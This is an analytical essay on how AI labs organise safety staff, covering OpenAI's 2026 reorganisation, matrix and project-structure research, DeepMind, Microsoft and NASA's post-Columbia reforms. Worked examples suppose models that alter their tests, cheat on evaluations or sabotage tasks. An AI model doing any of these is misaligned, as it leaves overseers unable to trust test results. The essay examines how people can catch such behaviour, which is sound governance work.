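Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, made a version of this case to his staff. On 10 July 2026, Zeff reported in Wired that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving after a reorganisation meant to integrate safety and research. Heidecke had succeeded Lilian Weng in 2024. His work covered model alignment, rule-based rewards (training scores for following written rules) and evaluations of dangerous capabilities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

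| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety systems | Leaves the company |
| Mia Glaese | Vice-president of research and head of alignment | Vice-president of research and safety, with the safety teams reporting to her |
| Saachi Jain | Had led safety teams | Interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese |

Zeff did not name Heidecke's manager, so it is unclear how separate the safety teams had been from research. According to aidatumpoint's critical blog post *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, Glaese reports to Chen. In August an OpenAI spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety", without "interim". The appointment may have become permanent, or the spokesperson may have used the title loosely.

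In his memo, Chen cited faster training, shorter release cycles and the coordination problems that followed. He added in a statement to Zeff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product, and launch decisions". These are good reasons to move safety staff closer to capability and release teams, but weaker reasons for the change OpenAI announced, which concerned top managers. None of the published accounts describes an evaluator or an alignment researcher moving into a capability team.

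How much closer the reorganisation brought safety staff to model training depends on what else Glaese managed. If her research staff worked mainly on alignment, OpenAI had mainly joined two groups of safety staff. If they also trained the most capable models, the people who train models and the people who check them now share a manager below the chief research officer, and that manager can change a training run without negotiating with another department.

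According to The Next Web, critics say a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay a product. When a research leader and a head of safety of equal rank disagree, they have to take the dispute to someone more senior. In the joint post, Glaese can settle such a dispute herself. That will often be quicker, and she has the technical background to judge it, but her superiors may never hear the argument she rejected.

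### What happened to the Preparedness team

The argument about the Preparedness team began a few weeks later. In a job advertisement, OpenAI listed the team's tasks as measuring and predicting the abilities of frontier models, keeping safeguards on track for extreme threats, and coordinating other staff around the Preparedness Framework. Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February, still headed the team in July, as Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted.

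The Financial Times reported that OpenAI closed its preparedness team at the end of July, but OpenAI denies closing the team. Adnkronos' Italian summary of the report, *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, says Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on AI systems that improve themselves. Dent (2026) gives the reported reason as streamlining in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, which has little to do with Chen's argument for earlier involvement. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carried the company's denial in the same words as The Next Web.

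Both sides accept that separate subjects now have their own named leaders. The three subjects in the company's denial match the categories that OpenAI tracks under its Preparedness Framework, so each category has a leader. The two accounts conflict on whether a Preparedness team still exists as a unit. The company did not say who leads it, or whether the specialists in the three subjects still plan their work together. It is also unclear whether the existing teams that took over the work were safety or research teams. If they were safety teams, OpenAI had divided a department by subject, and the episode offers little evidence about placing safety staff among the people who train models.

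The Next Web concluded that "no single team now holds the whole picture". Jain, to whom all three leaders report, could still have that overview, and so could the Safety Advisory Group. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reported that an earlier restructuring had placed all safety governance under that group, then chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. But Agarwal left OpenAI in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, the same month that Heidecke left and the team reportedly ended. Whatever the reporting structure, three people who had seen risks across several subjects left or changed jobs within weeks.

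Brockman wrote in August that OpenAI had underestimated its models' cyber capabilities. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* reported this admission alongside the loss of the central team, which it treated as settled fact, and noted that OpenAI had not said who now signs off on capability assessments. But the attack on Hugging Face that exposed the mistake took place in mid-July, before the team's reported closure. The central team had not prevented the underestimate, so the episode cannot show that dividing the team caused it.

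### Allen's conditions for a project structure

In *Organizational Structure, Information Technology and R&D Productivity* (1986), Allen also set out three conditions for deciding whether a company should put its specialists in departments or project teams. He argued that engineers stay competent largely by talking to colleagues in the same field. A department keeps those colleagues together, while a project team makes it easier to coordinate different kinds of work. Departments therefore make more sense when knowledge in the field changes fast or when projects are long, because a specialist on a long project loses touch with the field. Project teams make more sense when the parts of a project depend heavily on one another.

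How much of an evaluator's knowledge goes out of date during a project depends on how fast the field changes and how long the project lasts. Suppose that half of what she knows about drawing out a model's hidden abilities goes out of date every six months, and that she learns nothing new while she works apart from other evaluators. About 71 per cent of that knowledge would still be current after a three-month project (0.5 raised to the power 3/6), but only 12.5 per cent after 18 months. Real evaluators read papers and talk to friends, so they would lose less, but they would still lose far more in an 18-month posting than in a three-month one.

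Chen's reasons fit two of Allen's conditions, and both favour the project team. Shorter release cycles mean shorter projects, and bigger coordination problems suggest that the parts depend more on one another. Chen left out how quickly safety knowledge changes. That favours the department, because a test that separated safe from dangerous models last year may be useless for this year's models.

Short release cycles also help only if specialists return to their own group between releases or rotate among programmes. An evaluator's skills depend on how long she stays away from other evaluators. If she finishes one release of the coding model and starts on the next, her posting may last three years even though no release takes longer than three months.

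In the invented lab, the case for joining another team varies by specialism. The alignment researchers who adjust graders have the strongest case because they depend on the capability team from day to day. Safeguards engineers have a similar reason to join the release team, since a filter has to fit one product and its users. Evaluators also work back and forth with the capability team, but it can send them checkpoints, and their methods go out of date quickly. Monitoring staff can run one system for all three programmes and would gain little from splitting up. On these rough judgements, the lab would move six of its 12 specialists and keep the other six together. It would then have no alignment researcher free to study future models unless it hired a fourth.

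### What project organisations fail to learn

Michael Hobday, an innovation researcher at the University of Sussex, studied what companies lose when they organise mainly around projects. *The Project-Based Organisation* (2000) compares two large equipment projects at one company, one run through a project-based organisation and the other through a matrix with stronger specialist departments. But the project-based organisation responded better to its client, combined different kinds of knowledge well and coped with problems as they arose. These strengths are relevant to an AI lab because training a frontier model involves the same kind of uncertainty.

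Hobday found that project-based organisations were weak at routine work, sharing resources between projects, developing technical skills across the company and learning from one project to the next. When a project ends, its members go straight to new work, and no project leader gains from paying them to write down lessons for somebody else. A company can therefore solve the same problem several times without noticing.

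Two projects at one equipment maker are a narrow basis for a general rule. An AI lab should also have an advantage over the equipment maker, because its programmes often share code, training methods and even a base model, so a repair to a shared file can reach several programmes. Faults can spread the same way, though, and the lab then needs somebody who recognises the same fault in more than one place.

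### How the failures look with 12 specialists

In the project structure, each programme has only one evaluator. Suppose a lab has three programmes, and its models normally alter their tests in 2 of every 100 attempts. In the same week, each evaluator sees 4 cases in 100 attempts. Chance alone would produce at least that many about 14 per cent of the time, so each evaluator reasonably records the result as noise. Together, the results show 12 cases in 300 attempts, and chance would produce at least that many only about 2 per cent of the time. The lab probably has a problem in a training method that all three programmes share, and the evaluators missed it because nobody had the job of combining their results.

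Even a person with that job could struggle, because methods diverge when teams adapt them separately. The flagship's evaluator reports that the model cheats in 3 per cent of attempts. Her colleague on the small model lets it try each task ten times and reports the share of tasks on which it cheats at least once. If the small model also cheats in 3 per cent of attempts, independently each time, she will report about 26 per cent (1 − 0.97¹⁰). An executive who compares the two figures could send help to the wrong programme. Each evaluator may have had a good reason for choosing the measure that suited her team, but if they had shared a manager, they would probably have noticed the difference within a week.

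Some evaluators' skills also go out of date faster than others'. The small model's evaluator rarely sees the dangerous abilities that appear first in the flagship, so she gets little practice testing for them. If the flagship's evaluator resigns, she is one of only two people in the lab who might take over. A safety department could have assigned her to the flagship for part of every month.

The programme leader's deadline does the most direct harm. Suppose the coding model is due to launch in three days, and the full test for a rare kind of sabotage uses 500 tasks and takes five days. The leader, who writes the evaluator's appraisal, asks for a 100-task version that takes one day. If the model sabotages 1 task in 100, the chance of finding no sabotage is less than 1 per cent with the full test and 37 per cent with the short one. Whichever test missed it, the report could truthfully state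 that the evaluator found no sabotage. In a separate safety department, the head of safety could also agree to the shorter test, but the programme leader would have to ask first.

Separate safety teams face launch pressure too. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports behind 12 OpenAI launches, argued after leaving that the company's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson worked on safety transparency, including the system cards that describe the company's models (Mint, *Who is David Robinson?*). Most of his three and a half years there came before the July reorganisation, so his complaint reflects pressure from the release schedule and isn't evidence against embedding in particular.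 A project structure removes one of the few people who could have resisted that pressure for him.

A lab can fix some of these problems while keeping evaluators inside the programmes. It can pay one person to combine results from all three programmes, require a common core of tests, and rotate the evaluators every six months. Hobday suggested something similar in what he called a project-led organisation, where projects hold most of the power but there is some coordination between them. These measures take time away from the next launch, and a programme leader can cancel an evaluators' meeting or postpone a rotation whenever the schedule slips. To prevent that, the lab would have to give someone outside the programme real authority over the evaluators' tasks and pay, and each evaluator would then have two managers.

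## The case for a matrix with two managers

Aerospace companies commonly gave engineers two managers long before AI labs existed. According to PMI's *The Matrix Organization*, these companies had many projects too complex for a single department but too small to justify a separate organisation. They left engineers in their departments and gave each a second manager on the project.

A matrix takes a lot of resources to run. In *Designing Complex Organizations* (1973), the organisation theorist Jay Galbraith listed ways of linking departments, roughly in order of the resources they require. The list starts with direct contact between two people, moves through liaison staff, temporary task forces, permanent teams and managers whose job is to integrate the work of others, and ends with the matrix. Galbraith advised going only as far along the list as the work requires. For example, an evaluator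 and an engineer who can fix a faulty grader between themselves do not need a matrix.

*Matrix* (1977), by Stanley Davis and Paul Lawrence, who also co-wrote the plastics study, gives three conditions a company must meet to need a matrix. It must face outside pressure to attend to two things at once, have more information than one chain of command can process, and need to share scarce people or equipment. An AI lab clearly meets the last two, because test results change with every checkpoint and experienced evaluators are few. Whether it meets the first is more doubtful, because customers and competitors press it every week to launch, while pressure to be safe comes mostly after something has gone wrong. If a lab wants its two managers to be equally strong, its executives will probably have to supply the missing pressure for safety themselves.

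### What each manager protects

*Project Performance and the Locus of Influence in the R&D Matrix* (Katz and Allen, 1981) describes two pressures on engineers. Project managers want to release a product on time and within budget, while managers of specialisms care about technical quality and up-to-date methods. If the specialism managers dominate, engineers keep improving the product and finish late. Project managers who dominate may sacrifice quality to the schedule and, over the years, let the company's skills decline.

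In a matrix, a lab's safety evaluator would report to both the head of safety and a programme leader. The head of safety would protect the quality of her work, including which test she uses, how much evidence is enough, and whether her skills stay current. The programme leader would make sure that engineers use her findings to change the model. A separate safety department can produce a sound result that no engineer acts on, while in a project structure a programme leader can replace a 500-task test with a 100-task version without telling anyone outside the programme. An evaluator with two managers would tell the head of safety about the shorter test and the programme leader about a failed one.

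The two managers will therefore disagree openly about matters that one manager would have settled alone. Those disagreements are useful to the lab's executives. If the head of safety and the programme leaders argue about testing time before every launch, the launch schedule is probably too tight. With a single manager, the only sign of this problem could be a series of slightly shorter tests.

### An evaluator asks for two more weeks

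Suppose the coding model is due to launch in five working days. The lab treats a model as dangerous if it can complete 40 per cent of a set of cyberattack tasks. The evaluator first measured 22 per cent, then gave the model better tools and measured 31 per cent. She wants two more weeks to find out how much higher the score would go with even better tools. The programme leader sees that the model is nine points below the threshold and that customers already know the launch date.

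The textbook *Project Management* (Larson, 2020) describes the usual division of decisions in a matrix. The project manager decides what needs doing, when, and with how much money. The manager of the specialism decides how to do it. They negotiate over who does the work and whether it is finished. The programme leader can therefore ask whether a model crosses the cyber threshold and set the date for an answer, while the head of safety chooses the test. But the request for two weeks concerns the date, the method and whether the work is finished, so each manager can reasonably claim the decision.

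The evaluator takes the request to both managers at once, so that neither hears it second-hand. The matrix helps here because each manager controls something the other lacks. The head of safety can lend her the other two evaluators, which would cut the work from ten working days to three or four if it divides cleanly. The programme leader can provide computing power and an engineer who knows the model's tools. Together, the managers might get an answer before the launch date, which neither could have done alone.

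If the two managers can't agree, the evaluator's next appraisal starts to influence which one she follows. Katz and Allen warned of a "paper matrix", in which the organisation chart shows two managers but employees believe that only one controls their pay and promotion, so they follow that manager when the two disagree. If the head of safety alone tells the evaluator about her pay rise, she will conclude that the programme leader's opinion did not count, even if both managers decided on the rise together.

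Katz and Allen would have both managers visibly share the appraisal. For an evaluator, that would bring back some of the trouble that a separate department avoids, because the programme leader could mark her down for asking for the two weeks. A lab could limit the damage by asking the programme leader only whether her reports were clear and arrived when promised, and letting the head of safety judge whether her testing was sound, but she would still know that a delayed launch had annoyed someone with a say in her pay.

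When the two managers cannot agree, the decision goes to the lowest-ranking manager above them both, the chief research officer in the invented lab. That executive may not be neutral, being responsible for the models' progress as well as their safety. The lab also needs a rule for what happens while the dispute is open. The programme leader can win by delaying a reply for five days if the launch goes ahead unless somebody cancels it, and the head of safety can win the same way if the launch waits until both managers agree. A lab without a written rule will probably launch, because the date is already set.

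### Weak, balanced and strong matrices

Matrices differ in how much power the project manager has. Larson distinguishes three forms, which would treat the evaluator's request differently.

| | Weak matrix | Balanced matrix | Strong matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme leader | Draws up schedules and collects progress reports | Decides what the programme needs and by when | Decides what specialists do and when, and has the final say on major decisions |
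| Head of safety | Decides who does what and when | Assigns evaluators and decides how they test | Remains the evaluators' formal manager and gives advice when asked |
| The request for two weeks | The head of safety decides | The two managers agree or go to the chief research officer | The programme leader decides |

"Weak" and "strong" describe the project manager's power in a matrix, so the head of safety has the most influence in a weak matrix and the least in a strong one. Even in a weak matrix, the head of safety controls only the evaluator's time. The release team could launch the model before the evaluator had finished testing it, unless the lab had a release gate that required her result.

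A matrix can be anything from nearly a project structure, when it is strong, to nearly a department, when it is weak. An executive who announces that safety staff now have two managers has therefore said little about how much influence the head of safety will have.

### What Katz and Allen measured

Katz and Allen surveyed more than 2,000 engineers and scientists on 201 project teams in ten American organisations, including government laboratories, non-profit firms, and aerospace and electronics companies. They studied the 104 projects in which at least a quarter of the members had two managers. Members rated on a seven-point scale which manager had more influence over the details of their work, their pay and promotion, their selection for the project, and the wider organisation. Katz and Allen counted influence as balanced when the average rating was between 3.5 and 4.5.

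Senior managers, at least one level above both managers, rated each project's performance by whether it was doing better or worse than they expected. Four or five of them rated each project on average, and they largely agreed with one another.

The two managers rarely had equal influence. In almost 80 per cent of projects, members thought the manager of their specialism had more influence over pay and promotion. In more than half, they thought the project manager had more influence over the details of the work. The two managers had equal influence in the wider organisation in only 13 per cent of projects.

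Projects were rated highest when the two managers had roughly equal influence inside the project (over work, pay and selection taken together) and the project manager had more influence in the wider organisation. Ratings were lowest when the two had equal influence in the wider organisation. Successful projects might have made their managers influential, so Katz and Allen looked separately at project managers who had been in place for less than two years. Even among their projects, ratings averaged 3.56 out of 5 when the project manager was more influential, 3.22 when the other manager was, and 3.07 when neither was. Two years may be too short for a manager to build a reputation on one project, but managers who were already influential might have been given easier projects.

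The version that Katz and Allen published in the *Academy of Management Journal* in 1985 covered 86 teams in nine organisations. As in the 1981 draft, teams performed better when the two managers had balanced influence over pay and the project manager had more influence in the company. They also performed better when the manager of the specialism had more influence over technical details, whereas in the draft they had done better with balanced influence, by a margin just short of statistical significance. The later result supports letting the head of safety decide how to test a model, but only weakly, because the finding changed between two versions of the same study.

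The result about the wider organisation is the uncomfortable one for safety staff because, applied directly, it would mean making a lab's programme leaders more powerful than its head of safety.

### Larson and Gobeli's surveys

Erik Larson and David Gobeli reached a similar conclusion from larger samples. For *Matrix Management* (1987), they collected data from 500 managers who had experience in product development. The three forms of matrix were about equally common, and the managers considered the strong form the most effective.

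*Organizing for Product Development Projects* (Larson and Gobeli, 1988) compared 540 projects on cost, schedule and technical performance. The projects came from industries including pharmaceuticals, aerospace, software and household goods, according to teaching slides from Universitas Esa Unggul, *Project Organization Forms and Project Performance* (2020). Balanced and strong matrices did about as well as dedicated project teams. The results gave little support to departments or weak matrices.

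Companies may choose different structures for easier projects, so Larson and Gobeli (1989), in *Significance of project management structure on development success*, controlled for other influences on success in a sample of 546 projects. Departments and weak matrices still did worse than the other structures. The strong matrix met schedules better than the balanced one and controlled costs better than the project team.

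Other researchers doubt that the structure makes a measurable difference. Lechler and Dvir wrote in *An alternative taxonomy of project management structures* that empirical studies had not found significant evidence of a link between structure and success. They blamed the practice of sorting projects into structural types fixed in advance. Larson acknowledges in his textbook that most of the research is about what is best for a particular project, while a company also has to consider its other needs.

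That limitation is more serious for safety work, because cost, schedule and technical performance are all measures of delivery. Suppose two labs each plan 100 launches, and 10 of the models have a serious hidden fault. The first lab catches 5 of the faults and raises no false alarms, so it launches 95 models on time, 5 of them dangerous. The second catches 9 faults but also delays 6 sound models, so it launches 85 on time, 1 of them dangerous. The first lab would rank higher in a survey of schedules and costs. Senior managers asked whether each project had met their expectations would also rank it higher, unless they already knew about the 5 faults it missed.

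Technical performance partly covers safety for a medical instrument, but a coding model can write excellent code for customers and also be able to help with a serious cyberattack. The surveys are good evidence that a strong project manager helps a company deliver. They don't show whether that manager should outrank a lab's head of safety, and the same features that helped delivery could let a fault through.

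### How a matrix goes wrong

By the late 1970s many companies regretted adopting the matrix. Consultants at *McKinsey Quarterly* wrote that it "often bogs down hopelessly in practice". Davis and Lawrence, who supported the matrix, described its failures in more detail in their book *Matrix* and in the 1978 *Harvard Business Review* article "Problems of Matrix Organizations".

Davis and Lawrence regarded some rivalry between the two managers as normal, since each is supposed to push for different priorities. It becomes a power struggle when one tries to defeat the other. In a lab, the programme leader might fill the evaluator's week with requests until she had no time for the tests that all three programmes share. The head of safety might respond by recalling her to those tests a week before launch. Davis and Lawrence pointed out that the matrix ends if either manager wins. In a lab, the programme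 leader is the likelier winner, because a launch brings in money and a well-run test usually doesn't. The lab would then have a project structure, and the second reporting line would exist only on the organisation chart.

"Problems of Matrix Organizations" uses the term "decision strangulation" for cases where employees clear every decision with both managers, or the managers pass every dispute to their superior. Suppose each of the 12 specialists has one dispute a month. The chief research officer hears three a month if the two managers settle three-quarters of them, and six if they settle half. Most will come in the weeks before a launch, when the chief research officer has least time. An urgent warning about a model's dangerous ability may then wait behind an argument about who pays for computing.

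Endless meetings have a different cause. Davis and Lawrence found that some managers thought a matrix required a group to make every decision, a mistake they called "groupitis". To decide on the evaluator's two weeks, both managers, the safeguards engineer, the alignment researcher and someone from the release team might meet. They would be tempted to compromise by postponing the launch by two days, which would give the evaluator seven working days instead of ten. If the improved tools took eight working days to build, the lab would delay the launch and still get no new result.

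Davis and Lawrence also described a drift towards anarchy, in which nobody is sure who is in charge. An evaluator who tells both managers that a checkpoint is cheating may find a week later that neither has acted because each assumed the other would. A lab can prevent this fairly easily by naming one manager to respond to each type of finding.

Companies often abandoned the matrix when business turned bad, even if the matrix had not caused the trouble. An AI lab might do the same when a competitor launches first. Executives could let the programme leader decide alone until the new model is out, intending to bring back the second manager afterwards. Safety staff would then lose their say during the launch, when they most needed it.

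Time would reduce some of these problems. Larson reports that experts expect a matrix to take three to five years to mature, and describes many of its difficulties as growing pains. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, closed it and merged the management of safety and research within about three years. A lab that reorganises this often might go through the early difficulties several times without its matrix ever maturing.

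### Google DeepMind's safety researchers and Gemini

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, described its organisation most fully in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024). The AGI Safety and Alignment team consisted of alignment researchers and a Frontier Safety group, which tested models for dangerous capabilities. The team belonged to a larger AI Safety and Alignment organisation under Anca Dragan. That organisation also included Gemini Safety, which worked on safety training for the current Gemini models, and a group studying how to align models with a range of values and viewpoints. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, was the AGI team's executive sponsor.

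Dragan headed both the researchers who studied future systems and the staff who trained Gemini to be safe, so she could settle a disagreement between them. This resembles a department more than a matrix, because both groups were safety staff and shared one head. An executive sponsor can argue for a team's budget without managing its members.

The AGI team has since begun working more closely with the people who build Gemini. Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team used to avoid Gemini's immediate priorities because they took a lot of effort and seemed unlike future risks. The team changed its mind because it now expects current models to resemble those that will speed up AI research. Deep Alignment, a newer group within the team, chooses projects that should also work on future models, then works with Gemini teams to get them into production.

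One project involved probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. Adding them to Gemini was complicated because they affect many parts of the system that runs it. Shah and Farquhar credit the company's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks, with getting such work started well before the company needed it. This is the team's own assessment, but it is sensible to have a central group identify early what a product will need when its own engineers have no immediate reason to build it.

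Frontier Safety work has also spread from the AGI team to many teams across Google. A central team could hardly have done all of it, since Google uses its models in many products. The AGI team had between 30 and 50 people in 2024, depending on whom one counted, according to a reply under the forum version of *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*.

Two review councils sit above these working relationships. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes the AGI Safety Council, led by Legg, which analyses risks and recommends safety measures. This council works with the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who led the company's responsibility work, co-chaired the second council. Council members can question a project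 without having any say in the pay or daily tasks of the people on it.

Google DeepMind has not published its individual reporting lines. Neither of the team's updates covers who appraises the Gemini Safety staff, whether a Deep Alignment researcher also has a manager in Gemini, or who decides when a safety researcher and a Gemini leader disagree about a launch. If Gemini leaders help to appraise the safety staff who work on their models, that part of the company is a matrix. On the published evidence, the company has a safety department whose members work on joint projects with product teams. That arrangement is much lower on Galbraith's list of costs than a matrix.

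### Microsoft's central office and its champions

Microsoft depends more on people whose main job is something else. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, described a hub-and-spoke structure in *The building blocks of Microsoft's responsible AI program* (2021). The hub included the Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules, a research advisory committee called Aether, and an engineering group that built tools to help teams follow them. The spokes were "Responsible AI Champs" in engineering and sales teams, who told colleagues about the rules, spotted problems and helped teams think them through. Microsoft had used the same structure for privacy, security and accessibility.

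*Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (Crampton, 2023) reports that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. For the other 220 or so it was one part of their jobs, whereas the invented lab's evaluator does safety work all week for both of her managers. When a part-time contributor's product is late, safety work competes with the rest of that person's job, and the central office may never learn which took priority.

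Microsoft has not said publicly who writes the champions' appraisals or whether the central office contributes to them. Product managers probably write them, since the champions belong to product teams. If the central office does not contribute, the champions are more like Galbraith's liaison staff than employees in a matrix.

The central office has some power over products. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard* (2022) requires teams to assess the likely impact of an AI system and to report sensitive uses to the office. These include uses that could affect someone's legal position, cause injury or threaten human rights. The office reviews these cases and can add requirements. For sensitive uses, it may therefore have more influence over the product than the head of safety would in a strong matrix, even though it manages no one on the product team.

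When a central office sets the rules, product teams still need someone nearby who can apply them. A former member of Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, which the company closed in 2023, told Schiffer and Newton that product staff would read the office's principles and not know what they meant for their work. The team used to show them how to apply the principles, and wrote rules where none existed.

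## The case for an independent function with power to stop work

When the two managers in a matrix can't agree about a launch, the decision goes to an executive who is responsible for both the lab's progress and its safety. Supporters of an independent function want someone who gains nothing from the launch to have the power to stop it.

Advocates of an independent function argue that it is needed even when executives act in good faith. Suppose, with invented figures, that a launch would earn a lab $100 million and that the model has a 5 per cent chance of enabling an attack that costs the world $5 billion, of which the lab would have to pay $500 million. The lab's own expected loss is $25 million, so an honest executive who puts shareholders first approves the launch. The expected loss to everyone is $250 million, so an independent reviewer required to count all of it would refuse. More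 testing would not settle their disagreement, because they already agree on all the figures.

An independent safety reviewer needs several protections together. If the chief research officer sets her pay, she has a reason to agree with him. If her computing budget comes from the programme she checks, the programme's leader can limit how thoroughly she tests. Even with her own budget, she can do little without access to the model's checkpoints and transcripts. And if she can only advise, the executive can still launch the model over her objections.

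The best evidence that such protections matter comes from banks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score reflected whether a bank had a chief risk officer, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored well before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans during it and a lower risk of extreme losses. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) reports better returns during the crisis at banks whose risk officer reported to the board rather than to the chief executive. But cautious banks may have been more willing to appoint strong risk officers in the first place. Banks can also learn from decades of defaults,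 while AI labs have no such record of the harms they fear most.

### Three lines of defence

Many banks and insurers divide responsibility for risk among three lines of defence. The first is the operating managers, who take risks and have to control them. The second is the risk and compliance staff, who set methods, monitor the first line and challenge its decisions. The third is internal audit, which examines whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

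Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, applied the model to AI companies in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023). Research and product teams would form the first line, a risk management team the second, and internal auditors the third. He argued that this would expose risks nobody was covering and help the board oversee management. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), he added that auditors could receive whistleblowers' reports. He also warned that audits slow work down and that senior managers can capture the audit function.

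The model places safety staff in different lines. In the invented lab, the alignment researcher who adjusts a grader is doing first-line work, because she is helping to build the AI model. The evaluator who judges whether the AI model has crossed a danger threshold belongs in the second line. An internal auditor would check whether the evaluator ran the full 500-task test and, if she ran the short one, who approved the change. The auditor would not test the AI model.

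A lab that moved all 12 specialists into an independent function would therefore lose the people who help engineers repair models. It could move only the three evaluators, but they would then have to limit their help, because an evaluator who redesigns a grader and then tests the new checkpoint is judging her own work. Either way, independence would reduce the exchange between safety staff and engineers that much safety work needs.

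### What investigators found after Columbia

NASA had safety staff in the right meetings before it lost a second space shuttle. On 1 February 2003, Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's organisation had contributed to the accident as much as the foam had.

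Safety representatives had attended the meetings about the foam strike, but the board found that they accepted the analysis without questioning it independently. Their organisations depended largely on the Shuttle programme for money. After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, a presidential commission had recommended a headquarters safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office, but by 2003 it handled policy, advice and budgets and did not direct safety work.

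The safety staff also lacked the means to do detailed analysis of their own. They could approve the programme's conclusions or argue against them in a meeting where, in the board's words, "the other side almost always has more information and analytic capability". A veto alone would have helped them little, because they had no findings of their own to justify using it. The board also criticised managers for expecting engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, instead of requiring the programme to show that it was safe.

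The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. This authority would set technical standards, decide which events counted as anomalies, and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. Only it could grant waivers, which are formal permissions to depart from a standard. The Shuttle's design requirements did not allow foam to strike the vehicle, but foam had broken off on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. A programme that grants its own exceptions can relax a standard a little with each flight, without anyone deciding to abandon it.

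### What NASA built and then changed

In 2003 NASA set up an Engineering and Safety Center, whose engineers could run their own tests and analyses of problems in any programme. NASA then gave the new technical authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named senior engineers called technical warrant holders.

Nancy Leveson, Nicolas Dulac and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled this arrangement in *Risk Analysis of NASA Independent Technical Authority* (2005). In about 75 per cent of their simulation runs, the authority kept risk under control for a long time. In the rest, its effectiveness rose quickly and then collapsed. This share depends on the model's assumptions and is not a forecast, but the model shows how an authority could appear effective in its first years and still fail. Even a successful authority could weaken as years without accidents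 made its work seem less necessary.

NASA soon replaced the warrant holders. Under Michael Griffin, who became administrator in April 2005, it moved technical authority into the engineering, safety and medical organisations at its centres. These organisations employ many of the specialists who work on the programmes, so the people with authority stayed close to the engineering. The organisations are not funded by the programmes they check. Decisions that involve safety risk need their formal agreement, and a dispute can go up both chains of command to the administrator. In 2006, Griffin approved the launch of the shuttle Discovery over the objections of his chief engineer and his head of safety.

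After Columbia, NASA flew the shuttle 22 more times without losing a crew, but this is weak evidence that the technical authority made flights safer. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would be (111/113)²², or about 68 per cent. NASA had also changed the fuel tank and begun inspecting the shuttle in orbit, so nobody can isolate the technical authority's contribution.

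AI labs would have to adapt the precedent. A shuttle flew a few times a year and sat on the launch pad while officials reviewed it, whereas a model in training changes every day. The board's points about money, analysis and waivers still apply, because they are about who depends on whom.

### The rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, and some of the company leaders in the group may run work that it reviews. The group is closer to a second line of defence than to NASA's technical authority.

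The group has only a limited role in changing the rules it applies. The group and the company's executives may propose updates to the Frontier Governance Framework, but OpenAI's legal department runs the process. Material changes go to a board committee for oversight, and the company publishes its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI also assesses the framework at least once a year. The company's rewrite of the Preparedness Framework came as its models approached or crossed that framework's thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A company may have good reasons to revise thresholds that date largely from 2023, but after Columbia, investigators wanted somebody outside the programme to control such changes.

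Anthropic gives more power to a single person, its Responsible Scaling Officer. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, the officer approved relevant training and deployment decisions and made sure that the policy had enough resources to be carried out. The officer and the chief executive received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and shared their decisions with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Staff could report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously, and Anthropic promised that complaints about the officer could go to the board.

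In October 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer. He had the knowledge and standing to refuse a launch, but he also helped to lead the research he was meant to check.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0, which relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The old policy was already somewhat flexible, because it let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival had developed the same dangerous capability without them. An officer who refuses a training run is in a stronger position when a written rule requires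 the refusal, but under the new policy colleagues can reply that a competitor is close behind.

### How 12 companies scored

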